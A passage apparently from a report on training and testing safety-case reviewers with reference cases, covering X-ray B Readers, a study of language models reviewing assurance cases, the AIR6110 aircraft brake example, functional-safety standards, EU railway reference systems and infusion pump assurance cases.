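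An X-ray examination can also measure skill more precisely than an examination on safety cases could, because it can include more items. B Reader candidates spend under three minutes on each film, while a full safety case might take days. Suppose an examination contains only ten flawed cases, and an auditor catches 70 per cent of such flaws on average. She would catch between five and nine about 92 per cent of the time, so it would be hard to distinguish a mediocre auditor from an excellent one after one sitting. With short excerpts that each contain one doubtful step, she could answer many more questions per day, but they wouldn't test whether she notices what a whole case omits.

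### When the judge has a client

The best-documented failure of the B Reader system is that physicians' findings vary with who they work for, which has little to do with skill. Friedman, De and colleagues (2021), in *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, examined 63,780 readings by 264 B Readers from American miners' compensation claims. Physicians who worked mostly for employers found no pneumoconiosis in 92.6 per cent of their readings, compared with 58.5 per cent for those who worked mostly for the Department of Labor and 24.8 per cent for those who worked mostly for miners. Fifty-two physicians reported no disease in at least 99 per cent of their readings, while 18 reported it in at least 99 per cent of theirs.

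The groups did not all read the same films. But employers have most reason to order a second reading when the first found disease, so their physicians should have received more films showing disease. Lawyers may also pick physicians who honestly tend to find little disease or a lot, so the figures don't prove that money influenced anyone's readings. One comparison suggests that it sometimes did. Physicians who had ever worked for an employer found no disease in 77.2 per cent of their readings for the department, but in 90.2 per cent of their other readings. The mix of films and physicians may have differed between the two sets of readings, however.

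The gap was even wider in asbestos litigation. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) describes a study of 492 X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had entered as evidence. The original readers had found possible asbestos damage in 95.9 per cent of them, while six independent physicians found abnormalities in 4.5 per cent. According to AuntMinnie's *Part I: The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*, a lawyer who defended asbestos companies helped to start the study. That is a reason to treat the exact figures with caution, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

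A calibrated judge can therefore still give biased verdicts when a client pays for them. An examination doesn't detect this bias because it tests people when they have no stake in the answer. To detect it, someone has to keep comparing the judge's verdicts in paid work with those of judges who have no stake, as Friedman and colleagues did after the fact.

### Where the right answers come from

Training and testing both depend on the key, and a key can come from later events, from experts or from flaws that someone planted.

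Later events can show that particular claims were false but rarely that a safety case was adequate, even though they look like the most objective source for an answer key. If a manufacturer claims that no single fault can cause an overdose, and a single fault then causes one, the claim was false. The auditor may still have been right to accept the argument, because an accident will sometimes follow a sound case that the risk is one in a thousand. A record without accidents proves even less. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a serious accident is below 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent. The system still has a 77 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. And if the auditor rejects a system, nobody runs it, so a key based on outcomes contains no record of unnecessary rejections.

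Expert consensus is available for any case, including one about a system that nobody has built yet. It can also cover how much remaining risk is tolerable, a question that may have no factual answer. However, a judge's agreement with the consensus shows only that the judge applies the experts' standard, which may be mistaken.

The word "consensus" can also hide disagreement. In the Zimbabwean study, two matching readings decided a film's classification, but when all three readings differed and fell in different main categories, Moyo and colleagues used the B Reader's. So the consensus on some of the hardest films was one person's opinion. A library could avoid this by having its experts judge separately before any discussion and then publishing the split. A trainee who disagrees with a seven-to-five verdict has made a much smaller mistake, if any, than one who disagrees with a unanimous one.

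A seeded flaw is a defect that someone puts in a case on purpose. In a chemical plant's risk analysis, for example, a library editor could change the length of a pipe from 900 metres to 10 and leave everything else alone. Because the editor knows the error is there, the test can show whether a reviewer finds errors of that kind. But the rest of the case may contain real flaws that the editor overlooked, so a reviewer who objects to another passage isn't necessarily raising a false alarm. Seeded flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, which have usually survived the author's own checks. If every test case contains a flaw, reviewers will learn to keep looking until they find something, so the test also needs cases without seeded flaws.

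AI systems have short operating records, so the library would have to rely mostly on seeded flaws and expert verdicts to train and test judges. Seeded flaws suit the entries on reasoning and evidence, while the entry on remaining risk needs experts. The library should reopen any published verdict that an accident contradicts.

### Language models as reviewers

A developer or regulator could also give the first review to a language model. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about properties such as security. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now well behind the best models. Each model reviewed four published cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. For each case, it judged separately whether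 a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether it is complete and clear, and whether it withstands criticism.

Yu and colleagues gave the instructions in three ways. The plain version explained the notation and the criterion, a longer version added a step-by-step procedure, and the longest also included another case with a human review of it. With five repetitions of everything, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers then graded every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The averages were:

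| Model | Plain instructions | With steps | With steps and a worked review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the version with a worked review is the best, but in their averages nearly all the improvement came from the steps. Adding the worked review changed the score by less than a tenth of a point for three models, while GPT-4o got slightly worse. Because they used a single example, picked at random, rather than a library, this is weak evidence against reference cases, but it doesn't support them either.

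The models also rated the cases themselves, from 1 for perfect to 5 for totally flawed. Their average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about individual cases. Across the twelve combinations of criterion and instructions, a version of kappa for several raters ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve values were negative. The statistic somewhat overstates the disagreement because it treats a 2 and a 3 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 5.

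The grades record whether one researcher found a review informative, coherent and useful. None of these numbers measures whether a model reached the right verdict, and a well-written review can still miss the fatal flaw. Yu and colleagues explain that there is "no publicly available ground truth" for such reviews, because of commercial secrecy and security.

The researchers already knew about a few structural defects in the cases, which were the closest thing to an answer key. Two of the cases used the same label for different claims, and some claims had no support. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicated labels but not all, and they sometimes missed unsupported claims. In the pump case, two claims shared the label G3. The claim that the pump guards against giving too much of the drug had no support, as DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out. The other claim, about giving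 too little, did have evidence, but Gemini reported that both lacked it.

With a reference library, a tester could give the model cases without their answer keys, then count the flawed cases it accepts, the sound cases it rejects and the flawed cases it rejects for the wrong reason. Repeating the test would show how much the model's verdicts vary between runs. Comparing several models would show whether they miss the same flaws, in which case a panel of them would be little better than one. The tester would have to keep some cases private, since the public ones may be in a model's training data. Developers of medical software already have material of this kind. *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation* describes how six B Readers, each with at least 15 years' experience, labelled chest X-rays for checking software that diagnoses tuberculosis.

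It would also be cheap to test on models whether reference cases improve judgment. A tester could give the same model no reference cases, then one, then twenty, and see whether it catches more flaws in new cases. The results might not apply to people, but they would come within days and could help testers choose which examples to try on human auditors.

### The missing trial

There is little evidence on whether better reviewing would make systems safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), who work on safety cases at the University of York, judge the evidence for the value of safety cases to be weak. Much of it consists of interviews and accounts of successful projects, which they call little more than detailed anecdotes. They blame a shortage of public examples, companies' inability to share data, the lack of controlled studies, and the money and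 labour that such research takes. Accidents are also rare, so a study that relies on them may take years. The study they sketch would count software-related safety events on aircraft over five years of operation.

They don't conclude that safety cases are useless, and they note that most other safety activities also lack proof. They want researchers to spell out how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, then compare that account with rivals, including the possibility that the money would be better spent on detailed prescriptive rules. They expect careful observation of real projects to be more feasible than experiments, because no company will pay to do its safety work twice.

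Habli and colleagues mention no trial that trained safety-case reviewers on reference cases and then tested them on new ones. Yu and colleagues, who surveyed methods of reviewing assurance cases four years later, describe none either. The argument for training auditors this way therefore rests on analogy with the training of managers and X-ray readers.

Such a trial would avoid most of the obstacles that Habli and colleagues list, because it wouldn't have to wait for accidents or duplicate anyone's engineering. Researchers could divide 60 reviewers at random into three groups. One would judge a dozen cases and see the key after each, another would judge the same cases without the key, and the third would spend the same time with a checklist. All of them would then review new cases, some with seeded flaws, and do so again six months later. Comparing the first two groups would show what seeing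 the key adds to practice alone. Writing the cases would take the most work.

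## Worked examples in aviation, functional safety and railway rules

Several industries already publish worked analyses alongside their safety rules, mainly to show engineers how to apply a method. These analyses don't necessarily show whether a regulator should accept the result. European railway law goes further and lets a company justify a new system by comparing it with one that has already proved safe.

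### The brakes of an imaginary airliner

The best-known example in aviation comes from SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and vehicle industries. Roughly the last half of its 331-page *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996) follows the wheel brakes of a fictitious aircraft through a whole safety assessment. *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, which SAE published in 2011, gives a fuller version that takes the brakes of a fictitious airliner, the S18, from their first requirements to a finished design.

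The S18 carries 300 to 350 passengers and has brakes on eight wheels. Its engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they work out how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. For example, the brakes could fail when the pilot needs them or come on unexpectedly. Failures with more serious results are required to be rarer.

*Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) gives numerical limits for two brake failures. Loss of all braking during a landing or an abandoned take-off must be "extremely remote", meaning no more than about once in ten million flight hours. Unwanted braking of all the wheels late in the take-off run, when the crew can no longer safely stop, must be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

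A preliminary safety assessment then checks whether a proposed design meets these limits. One of its main tools is the fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top, such as the loss of all braking, and below it the combinations of component faults that could cause it. The S18's first design had one hydraulic circuit and one control computer, so some single faults could make it fail.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose a hydraulic supply fails once in 10,000 flight hours. An aircraft with one supply would lose its brakes a thousand times more often than the limit allows. With two independent supplies, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is well within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred disables both supplies, perhaps because their pipes run side by side, the chance rises to about 1 in a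 million, which exceeds the limit.

In the S18 example, assessing the design against a limit on how often an accident may happen leads to two new requirements, which also draw on experience with aircraft in service. The brakes must have at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure, and the control system must have two channels and several modes of braking. The second design therefore has a "green" circuit under computer control and a "blue" circuit that the pedals operate mechanically. It also has an accumulator, which stores pressure and takes over if the blue pump fails.

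The third design replaces the two control computers with one two-channel computer, which costs less and is easier to install and maintain. The fourth resolves a contradiction between two requirements. One put the accumulator downstream of the valve that switches between the circuits, while the other prohibited the alternate brakes from operating when the normal ones were in use. A simulation exposed the conflict, and the engineers moved the accumulator upstream of the valve.

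### A mistake in the example

Other engineers have checked this example unusually closely. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, by Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, describes how a team from Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, rebuilt the designs as computer models and used software to search for combinations of faults. The software attempted 3,150 fault trees and completed all but 61.

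AIR6110 reports the misplaced accumulator only in the third design, but the team found the same problem in the second. A fault in an accumulator placed there could apply the brakes without a command. The cost comparison that led to the third design therefore started from a flawed design. A student working through AIR6110 by hand could easily accept the second design, because it is accepted in the published answer.

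The team also found that AIR6110 leaves out important information it assumes readers already know, so they had to ask brake specialists to fill the gaps. These omissions may be reasonable in a document for aircraft engineers, but they would be a serious defect in a reference case for AI auditors, who come from several professions and share less background.

Even the fourth design lacks a clear verdict. The table sets some of the limits beside what Bozzano and colleagues calculated. A single fault is one that can cause the failure alone, and a pair is two faults that can cause it together:

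| Failure | Limit | Calculated probability | Single faults | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking | About 1 in 10 million | At least 1 in 2.2 billion | 0 | 6 |
| Loss of braking on one side, combined with loss of rudder or nose-wheel steering | About 1 in 10 million | At least 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Unwanted braking of all wheels late in take-off | About 1 in a billion | At least 1 in 40 billion | 0 | 1 |
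| Undetected unwanted braking of one wheel during take-off | About 1 in a billion | 1 in 8,300 | 9 | 12 |

The entries marked "at least" are lower bounds, because the software ran out of time before it found every combination. Two of the failures look far too likely, but that doesn't show the brakes are unsafe. The team left the phase of flight out of its models, so it counted unwanted braking at any time, whereas the limit for one wheel covers only take-off. The rudder and the nose-wheel steering also lie outside the brake system. The paper doesn't compare its results with the limits, so a verdict key would have to include whether the gap comes from the design or the model, which a newcomer could spend days working out.

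### What the method missed

The sharpest criticism came from supporters of a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her team at MIT developed. STPA treats accidents as failures of control and looks for unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, applied it to the ARP4761 brake example. Fabre (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes an earlier report on the work, which concluded that STPA identified hazards the ARP4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations.

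Another re-analysis, *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017), had a similar result. It reports three causal paths that are not obvious in the ARP4761 example and recommends treating them as potential hazards.

Neither result proves that engineers who follow ARP4761 on a real aircraft would miss these hazards. Authors simplify teaching examples and may leave out a hazard they would certainly have pursued at work. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) accepts in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but he is wary of overgeneralising from one example. He also agrees that the industry needs to do better than its traditional methods. The inventors of STPA also had an interest in the outcome and knew what the older analysis contained before they began. A fairer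 test would give each method to a separate team that had never seen the system.

Still, this argument depended on a public example. Aircraft makers rarely publish their own safety assessments, so critics of the standard method would otherwise have had little to cite.

### Who uses the brake example

Researchers use the AIR6110 brake example. *Architecture Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (2017) tests its tools on systems based on it. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which Honeywell, MIT and others tried out formal methods on a wheel-brake system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for the study, but the report states that it is not FAA policy, and research of this kind doesn't show whether or how the officials who approve aircraft use the example.

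The FAA recognises ARP4761 and its companion on aircraft development, ARP4754A, as acceptable ways to show compliance with its regulations, although neither has the force of law. That recognition covers the process, so an applicant cannot expect approval just because its brakes resemble the S18's.

SAE International describes AIR6110 as one way to apply the principles, accepts other formats, and warns that safety and certification are not the same thing. The example leaves out the aircraft-level documents that a manufacturer would have to submit for certification. It also presents the work in sequence, whereas real teams often develop the aircraft, its systems and their components at the same time.

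SAE's committee began revising ARP4761 in 2004 and finished in December 2023. SAE International lists the new edition at 692 pages, more than twice the length of the old one. According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from the engineering software vendor Jama Software, the main changes are that the revision formally includes whole-aircraft assessments in the process, recognises analysis with computer models, covers failures that cascade from one system to another, and includes an appendix on assurance levels, which determine how rigorously engineers must develop each component.

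*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) explains that the sequence now runs from functional hazard assessment through a preliminary safety assessment to a final one, at both aircraft and system level. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) remains optional, and states that other processes "may be equally effective".

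Fabre had suggested in 2014 that the committee should take an interest in the MIT criticism. Some of the changes address the same worry about complex, connected systems, but that doesn't show the criticism caused them. Nobody has published a measurement of whether the brake example made engineers' assessments more complete or officials' decisions more consistent. The example's demonstrable effects are on research, where it gave rival methods a common test and let outsiders find a mistake.

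### Examples that nobody has to follow

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a sensor that shuts a valve before a tank overflows. The general standard, IEC 61508, separates its requirements from its examples. Parts 1 to 3 contain the main requirements. Parts 5 and 6 are informative, meaning they help readers understand and apply the requirements but add no new ones.

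The binding text in a standard is called normative. A company that claims to follow IEC 61508 must meet the normative requirements that apply to it, but it can comply without using any of the examples in Part 5. Copying an example doesn't guarantee compliance, because the company's plant may differ from the one in the example. Even the normative text binds a company only if a law, a contract or the company's own claim of compliance requires it to follow the standard.

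Part 5 shows several ways to decide how reliable a protection system must be. The standard expresses the answer as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. One method is numerical. Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once every ten years without protection, and the company can tolerate one such accident in 20,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000:

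allowed probability of failure = tolerable frequency / frequency without protection = 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005

For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 3 covers failure probabilities from one in 10,000 up to one in 1,000, so this tank needs SIL 3. If another company tolerated one accident in 2,000 years, the same calculation would allow one failure in 200 demands, and SIL 2 would be enough. Both companies can use the worked method to do the division, but not to decide which accident rate is tolerable.

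A second method, the risk graph, replaces the numbers with categories. The analyst rates how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could avoid it and how likely the event is, then follows the branches of a diagram to a SIL. When Malm and colleagues tested assessors on ratings of this kind for machinery, the results varied widely. Part 5 presents its risk graphs as illustrations that each industry has to calibrate for itself, so an analyst who copies one unchanged skips calibration, which is the hardest step.

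Part 6 covers how to meet the requirements for hardware and software. It includes worked calculations of how often particular arrangements of components fail, and a scoring method for estimating what share of failures would disable two supposedly independent channels at once. This share is the one-in-a-hundred figure that undermined the benefit of the second hydraulic supply in the invented calculation above. Part 6 also applies the standard's tables of software techniques to two example systems, one for a chemical plant process.

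ISO 26262 adapts these ideas to road vehicles. Its Part 10 is likewise a guideline, and the other parts of the standard prevail if they conflict with it. One of its examples concerns a device that is convenient when the car is stationary but dangerous if it operates above 15 km/h. In the first design, one computer reads the driver's switch and the car's speed, then decides whether to operate the device. The improved design adds a second switch that cuts the device's power at higher speeds, so a mistake by that computer is no longer enough to cause harm.

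The example then shows how to divide the safety requirement between the two. Vehicle engineers grade such requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. They may split a grade C requirement into a grade B and a grade A requirement, as long as the parts that meet them are sufficiently independent. A reviewer could learn from this what a legitimate split looks like, but would still have to check whether the two computers in a real car are independent. If they share a power supply or a faulty speed signal, the same split would be wrong.

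An informative example might still influence verdicts. A certifier who recognises a calculation from Part 6 may ask fewer questions about it, and a company that uses an unfamiliar method may have to explain more. That would make decisions more consistent, but it would also make an error easier to miss if the familiar calculation didn't fit. There appears to be no published study of how often either happens, so the claim that these examples improve safety decisions is still unproven.

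### The planned examples for AI

The same approach is now spreading to AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC began with a technical report, which contains no requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes the properties of AI that are relevant to functional safety, along with its risk factors and the available methods and processes. A technical specification with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements in its first part, guidance in its second and examples of application in its third.

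The third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, TS 22440-3, is the closest that functional safety has come to a collection of AI examples. Its latest recorded stage is a committee draft, on which voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. Experts can still change the substance of a document at this stage.

DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, gives the planned scope. Some examples will put AI inside a safety function, as when a neural network stops a robot because it has recognised a person nearby. Others will put an ordinary safety function around an AI system, such as a light barrier that cuts the robot's power whatever the network decides. A third group will use AI to design, develop or check a safety function, for instance by writing its tests. (The robot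 illustrations are not DIN's.)

The scope includes examples of processes, methods, techniques and architectures, but no verdicts on whether a particular system is safe enough. It also suits machinery better than general-purpose models, because an engineer can say what a robot's emergency stop is supposed to do and build the rest of the analysis on that. It's much harder to specify the safety function of a chatbot that must help a biology student but refuse someone planning a poisoning.

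### When a comparison settles the verdict

European Union railway law comes closer to precedent. Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing the risk of significant technical, operational or organisational changes to the railway. The "proposer" is the organisation responsible for the change, such as a train operator or the company that manages the track. It uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on criteria that include how novel and complex it is and how bad a failure could be.

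For each hazard that it can't dismiss as broadly acceptable, the proposer has three ways to show that the risk is acceptable. It can apply a recognised code of practice, it can estimate the risk explicitly, or it can compare its system with a similar one, which the regulation calls a reference system. A reference system must meet at least these conditions:

1. It has already proved in use to have an acceptable safety level, and would still qualify for approval in the member state where the proposer wants to introduce the change.
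2. Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the system under assessment.
3. It operates under similar operational conditions.
4. It operates under similar environmental conditions.

If all four hold, the regulation treats the risks from hazards the reference system covers as acceptable. The proposer can also take the safety requirements for those hazards from the reference system's safety analyses or safety record, and must enter them in its own hazard list. None of the aviation or functional safety examples has a comparable legal consequence.

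The first condition requires the old system to have a good record and to be one that the authorities would still approve today. A signalling system from the 1970s may have run for decades without an accident and still fail to qualify as a reference, because the standard for new systems has risen.

Suppose an operator wants to fit automatic doors to trains on a mountain line, and identical doors have worked safely for years on a line near the coast. The coastal trains may fully cover the hazard of passengers getting caught in the doors, but they don't cover ice in the mechanism, because the environment differs. For such a deviation, the operator has to show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference, using another reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk. If it can't, it needs additional safety measures. Each hazard is judged separately, so one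 poor match doesn't invalidate the other matches.

The regulation doesn't define how close a match counts as "similar". Two assessors could agree on every fact about the coastal doors and still disagree about whether a line with twice as many passengers has similar operational conditions. Two of the ASSURANCE teams had the same trouble choosing a failure frequency for the ammonia tank. An independent assessment body has to check both how the proposer applied the method and the results. This should catch the most convenient comparisons, but it still relies on one body's judgement.

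In 2009 the EU's rail agency published a collection of examples to go with the method. It supports an earlier version of the regulation, which the 2013 version replaced. The examples include an organisational change, a change to drivers' hours, trains that run without a guard, the Copenhagen metro and safety in railway tunnels. One German example uses a reference system to derive the safety requirements for new electronic interlockings, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes.

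The agency drew these risk assessments from the experience of its staff and of experts in its working group, and companies had carried them out before the common method existed. The agency therefore matched each assessment to the steps of the regulation and pointed out what the assessment would need in order to comply. This makes the collection more useful than a set of model answers, because a reader can see where competent work falls short of the rules. A library of AI cases could similarly annotate arguments that developers have already published.

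The collection isn't legally binding, however, and it isn't a list of approved reference systems. A company can't show that its own driverless trains are acceptable just by citing the Copenhagen metro example. It has to find a real system that meets the four conditions and show that the comparison holds. Such a comparison can go a long way towards establishing that a system is acceptable, but it relies on a reference system that each company chooses for itself, not on the public examples.

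The regulation demonstrably changed the legal effect of a good match, since a proposer that has one doesn't have to calculate the risk of that hazard from scratch. Its supporters can reasonably expect this to save work and make approvals more consistent across member states, but it is unknown whether it makes them more accurate. The test also favours companies that already run a suitable system, because a newcomer may need safety analyses and accident records from a competitor that has little reason to share them.

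## Infusion pumps and the attempt to share medical assurance cases

American law also lets manufacturers justify a new medical device by comparing it with an older one. An infusion pump delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. To sell a new pump, a manufacturer usually has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in a submission called a 510(k), that it is as safe and effective as a similar pump already legally on sale. By 2010 that comparison was not very reassuring, because many of the pumps on sale had serious problems.

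*Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012) counts 87 infusion pump recalls and 56,000 reports of adverse events between 2005 and 2009. About 1 per cent of the reports involved deaths and 34 per cent serious injuries. A report doesn't prove that the pump caused the harm, but the FDA concluded that better design work could have prevented many of these events. Manufacturers had recorded the problem as "unknown" in some reports, and later analysis traced many of those problems to the design.

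The failures affected many manufacturers even though the industry had plenty of international standards. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues blame this partly on standards that mostly cover how to develop a device and set few requirements for what the finished device must achieve. The FDA therefore issued draft guidance in April 2010 asking manufacturers to include a safety assurance case (safety case) with their submissions for new or modified pumps.

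FDA published the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, in December 2014. It has no legal force, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law. Most companies would presumably still do what the people reviewing their product recommend.

In August 2010, only four months after the draft, The Gray Sheet's trade report *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported that FDA had found manufacturers' first attempts not particularly successful. The companies had almost nothing to learn from, since other manufacturers' cases were confidential.

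### Sample arguments for imaginary pumps

One public example did exist, in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009), which includes part of a case for an imaginary pump. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote it at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and invented the pump so that trade secrets wouldn't limit who could read the case. Four FDA employees helped them, including Richard Chapman, who later headed the branch that reviewed infusion pumps. FDA cited the work in its final guidance.

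Weinstock and Goodenough's best lesson is to start a safety argument from the hazard rather than from a requirement. Patients take pumps with them when they walk to the bathroom, so a manufacturer might require an alarm to sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Tests could show that a pump meets this requirement, provided they included old batteries and different electrical loads. But they couldn't show that 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to arrive, or that anyone will hear the alarm on a noisy ward. Weinstock and Goodenough therefore begin with the patient no longer receiving the drug and work down to the alarm. The argument can then cover the nurse's response time and the noise.

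Another part of their work turns the FDA's advice about user tests into a reusable argument. Suppose a manufacturer reports that test users made very few errors. Those users may have been more capable or more recently trained than ordinary users, and the staff collecting the data may have helped them. The argument has a separate claim to answer each doubt, so a reviewer can see which ones the manufacturer has ignored.

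Weinstock and Goodenough developed only the branch about how a nurse programs the pump and left the branch about malfunctions empty. Even the finished branch has a debatable step. A faulty key can "bounce", so that the pump registers one press as two and a dose of 5 becomes 55. The case cites a design document and error logs that show few or no such problems. It also uses a log to show that programming errors in general are rare. But these logs have the same weakness as the lack of tampering reports for the insulin pump, and a new pump would have no logs yet.

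Weinstock and Goodenough warn reviewers that a history of few problems is only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control. But they don't say whether the logs in their example are good enough, so two readers could study the example carefully, reach opposite conclusions about the logs and both believe they had learned the method.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania went further with a generic pump for patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), which lets patients give themselves extra doses of a painkiller. FDA had started the project by supplying safety requirements and a model of the pump's behaviour. Ayoub and colleagues translated both by hand into a form that software could check, generated part of the pump's code from the result, and tested the code against the model. They then wrote one argument that the pump is safe and another that the tools and evidence behind the first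 are trustworthy.

Ayoub and colleagues promised to make everything freely available, including the safety case. In January 2012, they reported that manufacturers had already used parts of the project to prepare 510(k) submissions. This is the clearest sign that a shared example reached real applicants, but Ayoub and colleagues don't name the parts or say whether those submissions did any better.

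The industry also produced its own material. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment, published TIR38, a guidance document on safety cases. It contains a safety case model for a generic medical device, a chapter on common mistakes, and annexes with example models and lessons learned. One annex is an assurance case template for infusion pumps from AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers. FDA staff contributed too, and the agency reports in its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the paperwork, that it spent two years on argument structures for its own guidance and for AAMI's reports.

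### From the patient's button to the evidence

The most detailed public example is the Open PCA Pump project, led by researchers at Kansas State University. Its pump is also imaginary. *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) explains that manufacturers keep real requirements documents highly confidential, so the researchers wrote simulated ones "to fill the vacuum". The project also includes design models, a risk analysis, test and verification material, and assurance cases.

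Overdose is one hazard that is easy to follow through these documents. A PCA pump delivers a low, steady flow of an opioid, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too many boluses can stop the patient breathing. FDA lists this hazard in its guidance, along with possible causes, such as a patient who forgets earlier doses or doesn't wait for the last one to take effect.

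The requirements document has one entry for a request that comes too soon and another for the maximum safe dose. The design includes a component called the patient bolus checker and a separate one for the maximum amount of drug per hour.

Thiagarajan, Larson and colleagues, in *Model-based Risk Analysis for an Open-Source PCA Pump*, then trace how the hazard could lead to harm:

| Step | Entry in the risk analysis |
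|---|---|
| Cause | The patient presses the button too often, which the analysis rates as "frequent" |
| Hazard | The pump delivers too much of the drug |
| Hazardous situation | The patient receives the drug while their health is deteriorating, which the analysis rates as a high risk with a remote probability |
| Harm | Respiratory depression, rated "catastrophic" |
| Control | The patient bolus checker limits how many presses count within a given time |

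The analysis uses a computer model of the pump with 121 component types and implementations. An analyst labels a possible error where it enters the model, in this case at the button, and writes rules for whether each component it could reach passes the error on, turns it into a different error or stops it. Without the checker, an early press would pass through the control software to the motor and cause an overdose. A program called Awas draws every path the error can take. After adding a control, the analyst can run Awas again to see which paths remain.

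This is useful evidence that the designers haven't overlooked a route around the checker, but much weaker evidence that the checker works. In the model, the error stops at the checker because an analyst wrote a rule that stops it there, and Thiagarajan and colleagues describe the checker as only partly reducing the problem. To show that a real checker works, someone would have to press the button repeatedly on a working pump, or prove that the code refuses the extra requests. The project has tools and material for this, but Thiagarajan and colleagues report no such result for the checker, so their risk analysis leads to no evidence for it beyond the model.

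The rule for the checker also covers a second error, in which someone other than the patient presses the button. Including this error looks like a mistake, because a component that limits the number of presses can't detect who made them. Patients who are too drowsy to press the button normally get no more extra doses, which protects them, but a well-meaning relative could keep pressing it at the permitted intervals. Although the hourly maximum would limit the total, even a permitted dose might harm someone whose breathing is already weak.

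Thiagarajan and colleagues suggest monitoring the patient's vital signs with other devices as a further control, but they don't analyze those devices. They also don't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on how hospitals use the pump and on the industry's best practice. It isn't clear whether their "high" rating already takes the checker into account. The Open PCA Pump gives a reviewer plenty of material to judge, but somebody would still have to decide whether the argument about the relative holds, what tests the checker needs and how much risk is tolerable before this hazard could be part of a reference case.

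### A template as a standard

Wassyng and colleagues, most of them at McMaster University in Canada, wanted to go beyond examples. In 2015 they proposed eventually replacing the existing standards with a template for each kind of device, such as infusion pumps or radiation treatment machines. Each template would exist before anyone started developing a particular device, and would include examples of the required evidence and criteria for accepting it.

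Their argument starts from the problem facing reviewers at FDA, who have to evaluate thousands of submissions every year. If every assurance case has a different structure, reviewers must work out how each argument fits together before they can look for mistakes, and they get little practice at recognising recurring weaknesses. With a common template, most developers would fill in the details without changing much else. Reviewers would see the same argument repeatedly and could learn where it tends to go wrong.

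Confidentiality is the second part of the argument. Wassyng and colleagues had seen industrial cases with no explanation of why the smaller claims add up to the larger one, but couldn't cite them because they were proprietary. For the same reason, manufacturers can't study each other's good and bad cases. A template written jointly by companies, academics and regulators would give everyone at least one good example, although Wassyng and colleagues expect it might be expensive to buy. If someone found a flaw in the template, the group could correct it once for the whole industry.

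This is a reasonable argument, but the group would first have to agree on a structure, and the public examples don't share one. Weinstock and Goodenough organise their case around hazards. Wassyng and colleagues are convinced that this is the wrong way to begin, because people improvise when a device doesn't do its job. They had heard of staff removing a protective cone from radiation machines because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. Their top claim is therefore that the device adequately does what its designers intended, with a tolerable risk of adverse effects, and they address the known hazards lower in the argument.

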